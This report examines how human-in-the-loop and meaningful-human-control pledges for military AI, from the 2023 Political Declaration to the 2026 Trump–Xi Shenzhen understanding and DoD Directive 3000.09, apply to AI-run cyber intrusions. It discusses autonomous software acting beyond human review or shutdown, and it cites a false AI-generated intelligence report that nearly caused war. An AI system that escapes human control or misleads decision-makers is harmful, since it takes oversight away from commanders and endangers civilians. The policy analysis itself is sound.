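# Human-in-the-loop declarations for military AI and their limits in fast cyber operations

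## What a human in the loop is, and how a military cyber operation runs

On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that humans should always take part in military decisions involving artificial intelligence (AI). He told CNBC that both sides accept that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. What would that rule require of a cyber operation, in which software may take many small steps between the order and the result, some faster than a person could read a description of them?

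Governments have made promises of this kind for years, alone and together. Most of the vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, meaning drones, missiles and gun systems that select and attack targets by themselves. Cyber operations, which use software to enter, watch or damage computer systems, were debated separately. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described two sets of UN talks with almost no participants in common. States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in meetings that outside experts and campaigners could attend. They discussed cyber security in closed groups of 15 to 25 governments, where the idea of "meaningful human control", by then prominent in the weapons talks, did not come up.

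### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, picks an action and carries it out. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts without a person approving, watching or being able to intervene in time.

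*Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on the war in Ukraine, describes two Ukrainian systems that give people different roles. The Avengers platform keeps a human in the loop for the decision to fire. It searches drone and camera footage for enemy equipment, and people validate the targets it finds before anyone fires. The Octopus interceptor drone has a human on the loop. It finds and destroys incoming drones under rules that people set beforehand, without a person approving each interception.

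Both cases have an obvious moment at which force begins. A network intrusion has no single trigger, so whether a human is in the loop depends on what counts as "a given action". Suppose a colonel approves an operation to shut down the computers on which an enemy air-defence headquarters shares its radar tracks. An AI system then chooses which flaw to enter through, which passwords to try, which machines to cross and in what order to shut down the servers, and it reports when it has finished. The colonel is in the loop for the operation, which could not have started without that approval, but out of the loop for every action within it. The colonel's government could truthfully say that a human was involved, as could a government whose officers had approved each step.

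Armed forces can narrow this gap with pre-authorised limits on targets, actions, duration and effects. A person approves the limits in advance, and the system then acts by itself within them. The colonel might restrict the software to certain servers, forbid it to delete data and require it to stop at dawn. Such limits help only if the software can detect when it has reached one, which is harder in an unfamiliar network than on a map. People still disagree about whether setting these limits counts as control at all.

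### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from that disagreement. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy, introduced it in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a commentary on British policy. It pointed out that nobody foresees an autonomous weapon operating without a human setting some parameters of its mission, but held that this alone was not enough. It called for meaningful control over *individual attacks*. The people planning an attack would need to know about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, and the likely immediate and later effects. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive act. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result.

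Article 36 (2016) later set out the two premises behind the phrase "meaningful human control". The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without real awareness of what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. On the second premise, a human can be in the loop and still lack meaningful control, because "in the loop" specifies where approval happens, not how good it is. Conversely, an earlier UNIDIR paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), recorded the view that people can exercise enough control by designing a system to behave reliably and predictably, with nobody in the loop for each decision to attack.

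UNIDIR also asked whether the control should be over the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) took the term to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. Article 36 focused on the attack because humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires legal judgements about attacks. It argued that people who judge only the larger operation may accept it for its broad expected outcome even though it contains individual acts that break the law. This argument bears directly on the colonel's case. An attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space, time or purpose, and greater autonomy tends to stretch that boundary.

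No definition of human control is generally accepted. *Human-controllable AI*, a review chapter by Liu and Xu (2025), describes the concept as still mainly academic and not part of humanitarian law. It also cites the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whose 2018 account ties control to moral responsibility. In their account, the mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons, and somebody must own that mechanism. Most definitions still share five elements, each of which looks somewhat different inside a computer network.

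- **Understanding.** The person knows how the system works and what surrounds the target. For the colonel that includes knowing what else depends on the servers.
- **Prediction.** The person can foresee roughly what the system will do. Article 36 reasoned that, in settings of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation mean less predictability and so less control. In a network the "area" is the set of machines that the software can reach.
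- **Time.** Review time is what a person needs to notice, understand and decide on a proposed action, and to transmit the decision. A system runs at machine speed when its next action comes sooner than that.
- **Power to intervene.** The order to stop must arrive and take effect. Software inside a network with no outside connection may be unable to receive one.
- **Accountability.** Identifiable people answer for the outcome, and Article 36 would include those who build and maintain the technology as well as the commander.

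Critics object that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have the same problem, since somebody would still have to say how much of each element is enough. The reply is fair, but it means that a government can endorse the phrase without accepting any particular amount of control. Speed is a further difficulty for cyber operations. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, note a debate over whether traditional forms of human control are feasible in fast settings, and give cyber warfare as their example.

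### The stages of a cyber operation

UNIDIR's 2014 paper raised the question of whether meaningful control is equally necessary at every stage of a military action, from collecting intelligence to deciding to attack. Answering it for a cyber operation requires knowing what people, or software in their place, decide at each stage. The stages below are in their usual order, though operators often return to earlier ones.

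During *reconnaissance*, operators map the target from outside, identifying which machines face the internet, what software they run, and which suppliers connect to them. In the air-defence case, somebody has to decide at this stage whether the servers are a military target and find out whether a civilian airport also relies on them. Software can do much of the mapping. An error in the map carries through to every later stage, including the approval.

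Operators may gain access through a flaw in a program, a stolen password, a deceptive email or a supplier's update. Using a flaw that the software's maker does not know about risks exposing it, so operators have to decide whether the target is worth that risk. Their route may also run through computers that belong to a private company or a neutral country. Vignard described automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds bugs and writes working attack code for them. She also described a 2016 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which machines had to patch their own flaws while finding their opponents'. With such tools, operators can leave the choice of entry point to the software too.

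*Movement inside the network.* The first machine an intruder enters is seldom the target, so the intruder collects passwords, gains administrator rights and moves from machine to machine to reach it. Along the way, the intruder must decide which machine to enter next, whether to wait or hurry, whether to avoid the monitoring tool or switch it off, and what to do if a computer turns out to belong to a hospital that shares the network. This stage usually involves the most decisions, and the least foreseeable ones, because the operators could not see inside the network when they planned the operation. Each decision looks technical on its own, but some determine whether the operation stays within its limits.

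*Effect.* In this stage, the operation disrupts, degrades or destroys something. Someone decides whether to go ahead, when, how much to damage, whether to keep the damage reversible, and how much harm to other systems to accept. Of all the decisions in the operation, these are the most like those in a physical strike. They are also the easiest to submit for human approval, since operators can often prepare their access well in advance and then wait. The exception is code that triggers on a condition, such as a date or the discovery of a certain machine, because the last human approval comes when someone releases the code, perhaps long before the effect.

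When operators withdraw, they decide whether to remove their tools and erase their traces or to leave a hidden way back in. They also have to check that the effect stayed within its intended limits. Code that copies itself may keep spreading after they leave. If they leave a way back in, the other side may find it and interpret it as preparation for a new attack.

### Defence, intelligence collection and effect operations

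A cyber effect operation can go through all five stages, but intelligence collection does not. It goes through reconnaissance, access and movement, and then copies data instead of doing damage. Until then the two may be identical, so a defender who finds foreign code in a network often cannot tell which is under way, and the intruder may later turn one into the other. This makes it hard to decide where to require human approval. A rule that requires approval only for the effect allows AI to run everything before it, including the stage with the most decisions, while a rule that requires approval for entry also covers spying, which is a much broader commitment.

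Defending one's own network is different because the defender has authority over the machines and ordinarily acts by blocking a connection, isolating a computer or undoing a change. Vignard noted that automated responses of this kind already ran outside real-time human observation or control, and asked when an automated response becomes an autonomous one. Read literally, a rule that humans take part in every military decision AI makes would cover a filter that discards hostile traffic, and hardly anyone could run a network if a person had to take part in each of the filter's decisions.

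Defence can also reach outside the defender's network. Vignard cites an allegation by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that there were indications MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme, could include automatic strikes back at the source of malicious code. Snowden warned that an error might lead to an accidental war. An automatic counterstrike is an effect operation even if its operator classifies it as defence, and the apparent source of an attack is often a computer hijacked without its owner's knowledge.

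### The instruments a state can use

A state's promise of human control over military cyber operations can take several forms, which differ in whom they bind.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it changes or ends |
|---|---|---|
| Internal directive | The government's own forces and officials, through the chain of command | The issuing authority amends, waives or withdraws it |
| Unilateral statement | Usually nobody in law; the state itself, if it clearly meant to bind itself | The government announces a new policy, unless the statement was binding |
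| Joint political declaration | Nobody in law; the states that endorse it, politically | A state stops following it |
| Leaders' oral understanding | Usually nobody in law; both states, if they meant it to and someone can prove the terms | Either side drops it or disputes its content |
| Treaty | The states that consent to it | The parties follow its rules, or the general law of treaties, on amendment and withdrawal |

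Two of the rows say "usually" because courts have found exceptions. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements, including its president's, had bound it to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court looked for an intention to be bound and said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly. Spoken assurances between governments can also be binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers only written agreements but does not deny legal force to unwritten ones. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, had given a Danish diplomat. Ihlen had written down what he said. Without such a record, it is hard to show what the two sides agreed, and harder still to show that they meant to be bound.

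The legal force of a commitment also doesn't determine how precise it is. A treaty could oblige its parties to keep "human involvement" without specifying which action needs approval. An internal directive could name the officer who must approve each stage of an operation, even though it gives other states no rights.

Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written joint declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The American account of the understanding on AI was spoken, in Bessent's interview. Fakti.bg noted in *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* that he did not make clear whether Washington and Beijing had agreed on any written mechanism to carry it out.

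## What the international declarations say

No written statement after the Shenzhen talks included the understanding on military AI, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. The texts that governments wrote over the previous seven years are therefore the best guide to what a promise of human control usually contains. They differ a good deal, so this section compares them on six questions: whom the text binds, how strong its main verb is, which decisions it covers, what the human must do, whether it covers cyber operations, and how anyone checks compliance. The verb matters because "shall" normally marks a duty and "should" a recommendation, while two leaders who "affirm the need" for something record only that they share a view.

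### The Political Declaration of 2023

In The Hague in February 2023, the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. That November, after talks with other governments, it issued a revised version, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. They included the United States but not China or Russia.

The declaration lists good practices, nearly all introduced by "should". States should review their military AI for legality, test it throughout its life and have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications". They should train the people who use it or approve its use, partly to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended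 ways. The declaration uses "will" only near the end, where the endorsing states undertake to implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so. Each government decides what information is appropriate, and no outside body checks it.

The February version had twelve measures and the November version has ten. The November version omits the measure that states should maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That measure was the only part of the declaration that tied human control to a particular decision. Its removal made little difference to the policies of the United States, Britain and France, which had made the same promise in a joint working paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

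The revision also shortened a sentence about personnel. The February version called for appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the US directive on autonomous weapons. The November version still calls for appropriate care but omits the reference to human judgment. Its remaining provisions on the human role are a responsible chain of command, trained users, senior oversight and a means of shutting the system down. A state could meet all of these without a person in the loop for any individual action, provided that somebody in the chain of command was accountable for the system.

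The declaration covers cyber operations, because its definition of AI includes entirely digital tasks. In the operation against the air-defence headquarters, the colonel should understand the software's limits, somebody should have tested it for this kind of use, and there should be some way to respond if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't require anyone to approve the choice of a password or a machine, or even the final shutdown. The hardest of these measures for a cyber force is probably deactivating the software inside a closed network.

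### The REAIM summits

The declaration debuted at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted with South Korea. The summits have also produced their own texts, each with a different list of endorsers.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the short, general Call to Action of February 2023. It calls for humans to remain responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. It also acknowledges that human oversight has to allow for people's limited time and capacity, which is the central difficulty in fast cyber operations and one that few diplomatic texts mention. However, it sets no rule about these limits and does not address what a commander should do when there is too little time for oversight.

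The Blueprint for Action, adopted in Seoul in September 2024, went further. Again, about 60 states endorsed it, including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. Under the Blueprint, responsibility can never pass to a machine, and appropriate human involvement should continue through development, deployment and use, with measures relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. The Blueprint also restored, in almost the same words, the nuclear clause that had been dropped from the Political Declaration ten months earlier.

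At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a list of 20 principles. The United States and China did not endorse it. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States were also encouraged to share information about their national oversight where their security allowed it.

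China's withdrawal after 2023 fits a pattern in which support shrinks as the texts become more specific. The American refusal in 2026 fits it less well, because the United States had endorsed a fairly specific text in Seoul and had changed its government in between. Whatever their reasons, both governments declined to endorse 20 written principles nine months before Bessent described their spoken understanding in a couple of sentences.

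The three REAIM texts cover military AI in general, including AI-run cyber operations. None of them specifies at which stage of such an operation a person should decide, or creates a body that could investigate a state's conduct.

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). According to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, the White House account also called for considering the risks of military AI carefully and developing it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese summary of the meeting repeated the position, so both governments put substantially the same commitment in writing, which they did not do after Shenzhen.

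The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the older nuclear clause also covered the actions that inform and execute a decision. A president who chose to launch because an AI system had misread radar data would still meet the statement's terms, because a human would have made the decision. War on the Rocks stresses that AI in early warning and intelligence analysis can raise the risk of escalation even if neither country lets a machine launch anything. It cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

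The nuclear half of the statement has almost no direct effect on cyber operations. Breaking into the network that carries an adversary's nuclear orders may be dangerous, but it is not a decision to use a nuclear weapon, so an AI system could do it alone without contradicting that half. The other half, on prudent development, is broad enough to include cyber tools but does not assign any task to a person.

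### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September 2026, and each government published its own account. The two can be read side by side in the quotations that War on the Rocks gives:

- **The Chinese account.** The two countries can continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse and abuse. It also includes a principle: "AI must be kept under human control."
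- **The US account.** The two countries agreed to establish a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents.

The dialogue is the only element common to the American and Chinese accounts. The strongest verb in either is "must", which appears in the Chinese account. It applies to all AI, civil and military, and the account does not specify which decisions a person has to make. The American passage sets up procedures but states no principle on human control. War on the Rocks notes that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and groups them with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War.

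The two sides also used different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article on what the two sides should discuss next, still called it an artificial intelligence dialogue. The difference matters if the wording determines what a rule covers. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human ability, so a rule limited to such systems would miss most of the software in use. Even a promise about AI in general would not cover the many fast cyber tools that follow fixed instructions and involve no AI, including code that copies itself from machine to machine.

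ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications. This September item might matter more to cyber operations than either sentence of principle. A working line between commanders could help after an automated intrusion that neither government had intended, though it would not put a person in the loop beforehand.

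### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the November meeting on CNBC. He said that, under the presidents' agreement, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff (2026) and The Straits Times both quote him. Later in the interview he gave the version about launching a "major military operation", but he did not elaborate on any of the three statements.

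The Chinese account differs in kind as well as in wording, because it presents human control of AI as Xi's recommendation to Trump. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence has no military wording and does not record that Trump agreed. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, likewise found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

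The claim that China accepted a rule about military operations rests on the description of one American official, Bessent. He may be right, since a Chinese official might well read a sentence about all AI as including military decisions, and Beijing had accepted human control over nuclear use in 2024. Trump's reported remarks are vaguer. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports him saying that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders want regulations. According to VOA, he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

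The written declaration that the two leaders issued with Putin that day covered more than nuclear war. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) also lists reform of the United Nations, more refined fuel and immunity for officials in international courts among the declaration's main commitments. The leaders could therefore have included a sentence on military AI, though a text with Russia may have been the wrong place for a bilateral understanding. Even the written declaration was weak. The Korea Times reported that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

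### "Any military decisions" and "major military actions"

Bessent's formulas cover different things. "Any military decisions that SI makes" includes even minor ones, such as a decision to scan one computer. But it requires little, because a person can be "involved" by approving, watching, setting limits in advance or perhaps just receiving a report.

The wording on "major military actions" covers far fewer cases but is stricter. It prohibits the AI from being autonomous, which rules out at least AI that acts with no human control. It remains open whether having a person on the loop is enough to make the system non-autonomous. The wording on launching an operation is the narrowest, since it applies only to the start.

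TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. These questions come up at almost every stage of a cyber operation.

The colonel's software, now moving through the enemy network towards the air-defence servers, finds two machines that would take it closer and picks one. This is a military decision made by an AI system, so "any military decisions" covers it. The wording supports two readings of what it means for a person to be involved. If being involved means approving, the software has to wait for the colonel at every such choice, and the operation can go no faster than a person can review it. If the colonel's original order counts as involvement,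 the phrase permits everything the software does afterwards, including crossing a hospital's computer that nobody expected to find.

Choosing between two machines is not a "major military action" in any normal sense, but shutting down the servers might be. The shutdown looks minor because it injures nobody directly and technicians might restore the system by the next day. If bombers cross the border an hour later because the radar picture has gone, the shutdown was the start of a major attack. A definition based on damage would let the software act alone, while one based on consequences would require human involvement. The consequences also depend on plans that the officers running the cyber operation may not know about.

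Some operations grow while they run. Suppose the headquarters shares a server with a civilian airport and the shutdown spreads to air traffic control. An action that looked small at approval has become large, with no new launch or other obvious point for someone to seek approval again. To apply the "major" rule during the operation, the software would have to detect that its effects were growing and stop for human approval, so the threshold would depend on the software's own assessment.

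Automatic retaliation raises the same problem and leaves less time to deal with it. A defensive system that strikes back at the apparent source of an intrusion makes a military decision, and Bessent's broad phrase requires a person to be involved in that decision. Under the narrow phrase, the system may act without one if the strike is minor, so something has to estimate how important the target computer is before the strike begins.

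"Any military decisions" and "major military actions" differ most in how they apply to intelligence collection. An AI system that enters a nuclear command network and copies files makes many decisions but damages nothing. The first phrase covers all of those decisions, while the second probably covers none, however alarming the other side would find the intrusion. Both phrases are also limited to the military. If a civilian intelligence service ran the same intrusion with the same software, its government could argue that no military decision took place.

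The Chinese formula is even less specific. AI that "remains under human control" could mean that somebody approves each step, or only that the state can still switch the system off. It may also refer mainly to the fear that highly capable AI will escape human direction, which has little to do with who approves a shutdown in an air-defence network. The narrowest reading common to both governments is that a person must have started the operation, a requirement the colonel's order satisfies.

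### The US–China dialogue

The two governments could use their new AI dialogue to settle these questions. It began in September during economic and trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired the talks, and the teams agreed on a channel for major AI incidents and on another round before the end of the year. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House promised that round by November.

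In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) both quote these words. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Exchanging practices does not oblige either side to adopt the other's, and the passages quoted in the two articles do not mention weapons or cyber operations.

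UDN reported that the next round would be on 27 November and that preparations were under way within the economic and trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. By then, five days after Shenzhen, the dialogue had produced a date, a list of topics and a plan for an incident channel, but no definition of human involvement. Because a finance minister and a vice-premier for the economy oversee it, the dialogue is also unlikely to produce detailed rules on military networks unless defence officials join.

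### The weapons convention and the General Assembly

The CCW is the only one of these processes that could end in a treaty. Its parties work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Under one, human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems "must be retained" because accountability cannot pass to machines. Another allows human involvement to take various forms and come at different points in a weapon's life, as long as the use of the weapon complies with international law. A government could satisfy this principle through careful design and testing, without human approval at the moment of attack.

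The principles mention cyber security once, as something for a state to consider when it develops or buys an autonomous weapon, to protect the weapon from hacking and false data. They never discuss cyber operations as weapons themselves. This matches the separation between the two debates that Vignard described.

An expert group has since worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises after each session. The 2025 drafts characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including through limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical area and scale of the operation. The colonel might set pre-authorised limits of this kind. The drafts therefore allow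 a person to approve limits beforehand without approving each engagement. They are still more exact than anything the United States and China have announced together, because they identify what a person should limit.

It is unclear whether the draft would cover the colonel's software. The software selects servers and disables them without further intervention, which closely matches the characterisation if states accept that code is a weapon and a shutdown is an engagement. The drafters had physical systems in mind. A limit on geographical area is clear for a drone, but much less clear for a program when the neighbouring computer may be in another country. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down, with both governments chipping away at the text.

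The General Assembly has no consensus rule, and opponents of a treaty are a small minority in its votes. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, with the United States and Russia among the five. The committee approved another in October 2026, and Anews reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted 163 states behind the resolution's call to negotiate an instrument. That figure is from the committee vote, and the full Assembly normally votes later in the year. These resolutions put pressure on governments but do not bind them. The Assembly has a separate track on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, which the Netherlands and South Korea started with a resolution in 2024. Cyber operations would fit more naturally there, but so far the track has mainly been used to collect states' views.

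The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva, had to decide what to do with the expert group's work. According to Løvold, a critic of the outcome who followed the talks, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were ready to do it in one year. He describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions, and both were gone from the text by half past three.

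The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group is to recommend the instrument's legal status. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold regards the result as a non-committal process over which Russia and the United States each keep a veto.

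Nakamitsu's reading has some merit because the group, which previously had only to consider and formulate *elements* of an instrument, must now produce the instrument itself. But António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the new mandate does not guarantee a treaty or any particular content. It also does not settle whether a person must approve an attack or whether code can count as an autonomous weapon.

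### The answers compared

| Text | Who is bound | Main verb | Decisions covered | What the human must do | Cyber operations | Compliance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 endorsers by late 2024, politically | "Should"; "will" for implementation | Development, deployment and use of military AI | Oversee, understand the system, be able to respond to failure | Included through the definition of AI | States publish what they think appropriate |
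| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, with the US and China, politically | A general call | Decisions made with military AI | Remain responsible and accountable | Within the subject, no specific rule | None |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, with the US, without China, politically | Mostly recommendations | Military AI, with a separate nuclear clause | Stay involved; exercise judgement and control over force | Within the subject, no specific rule | None |
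| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states, without the US and China, politically | Affirms and encourages | Military AI, especially weapons | Remain responsible within a clear chain of command | Within the subject, no specific rule | Voluntary sharing of information |
| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | The US and China, politically | "Affirmed the need" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control of that decision | Outside the nuclear sentence | None |
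| US account, September 2026 | The US and China, politically | "Agreed" to set up talks and a channel | None | Nothing specified | Possibly, as incidents to report | None |
| Chinese account, September 2026 | The US and China, politically | "Must" | None named; all AI | Keep control, undefined | Not mentioned | None |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | The US and China, if his account is right | "Should always"; "should not be allowed" | Any military decision AI makes; major military actions | Be "involved", undefined | Every step under the broad phrase, few under the narrow one | None announced |
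| Chinese account, November 2026 | Nobody; Xi's proposal to both states | "Should" | None named; all AI | Keep control, undefined | Not mentioned | None |
| CCW guiding principles, 2019 | CCW parties, politically | "Must" for responsibility, otherwise mostly "should" | Use of autonomous weapon systems | Retain responsibility | Only as a threat to the weapon | None |
| CCW rolling text, 2025 drafts | Nobody yet | Undecided | Identifying or selecting, and engaging, targets | Exercise context-appropriate judgement and control | Unclear | No international body |
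| CCW mandate, 21 November 2026 | CCW parties, as to further work | "Elaborate" | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided |

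## How national statements compare

The joint texts leave each government to decide what human control means in practice. Governments can specify the weapons, officials and exceptions in national policy. The United States has published far more of this detail than China, Russia, Britain, France or Japan, and its main policy on autonomous weapons explicitly exempts cyber operations.

### Directive 3000.09

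Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved its 2023 replacement, which has the same title. The core of the directive stayed the same, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the department's own news service.

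The core rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that their commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon complies if it leaves room for that judgment at any stage of the process. The glossary does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the US government explained that no single level suits every situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

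Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which to engage. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The difference depends on how specific the order is. An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A weapon ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is therefore autonomous.

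The directive permits such weapons, so it does not require a human in the loop. A commander who knew that the valley held no civilians could send the weapon there for two hours and approve none of its attacks. The commander would have used judgment beforehand, in choosing the place, time and type of target. The directive requires the weapon to be designed to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator.

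Under the US government's directive, a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person watches it and can override it. Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". If he was using the word as the directive does, a human on the loop would not be enough for a major action, and the United States promised more in Shenzhen than its policy requires. He may well have been using the word more loosely.

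### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

In the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second, they also look for evidence from realistic tests, a completed legal review, and a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could make it fail. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantially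 modified weapon needs a new review. But the officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, and have no part in approving an attack.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review. It also exempts autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage only objects. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt too. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack, such as jamming, as an example of such force.

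The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of these weapons. Legislative text from the U.S. Congress would require the defense secretary to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give its reason and expected duration.

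Outsiders have little way to judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still said little about how it applies the directive.

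### The cyber exclusion

Neither version of the directive applies to cyber operations. The 2012 text excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which may be slightly broader because it no longer refers to operations. The human-judgment standard, the testing rules and the senior review therefore do not apply to the code that a cyber unit uses to enter or damage a network. Both versions do discuss cyber security, but as protection for weapons against hackers, much as the CCW's guiding principles do.

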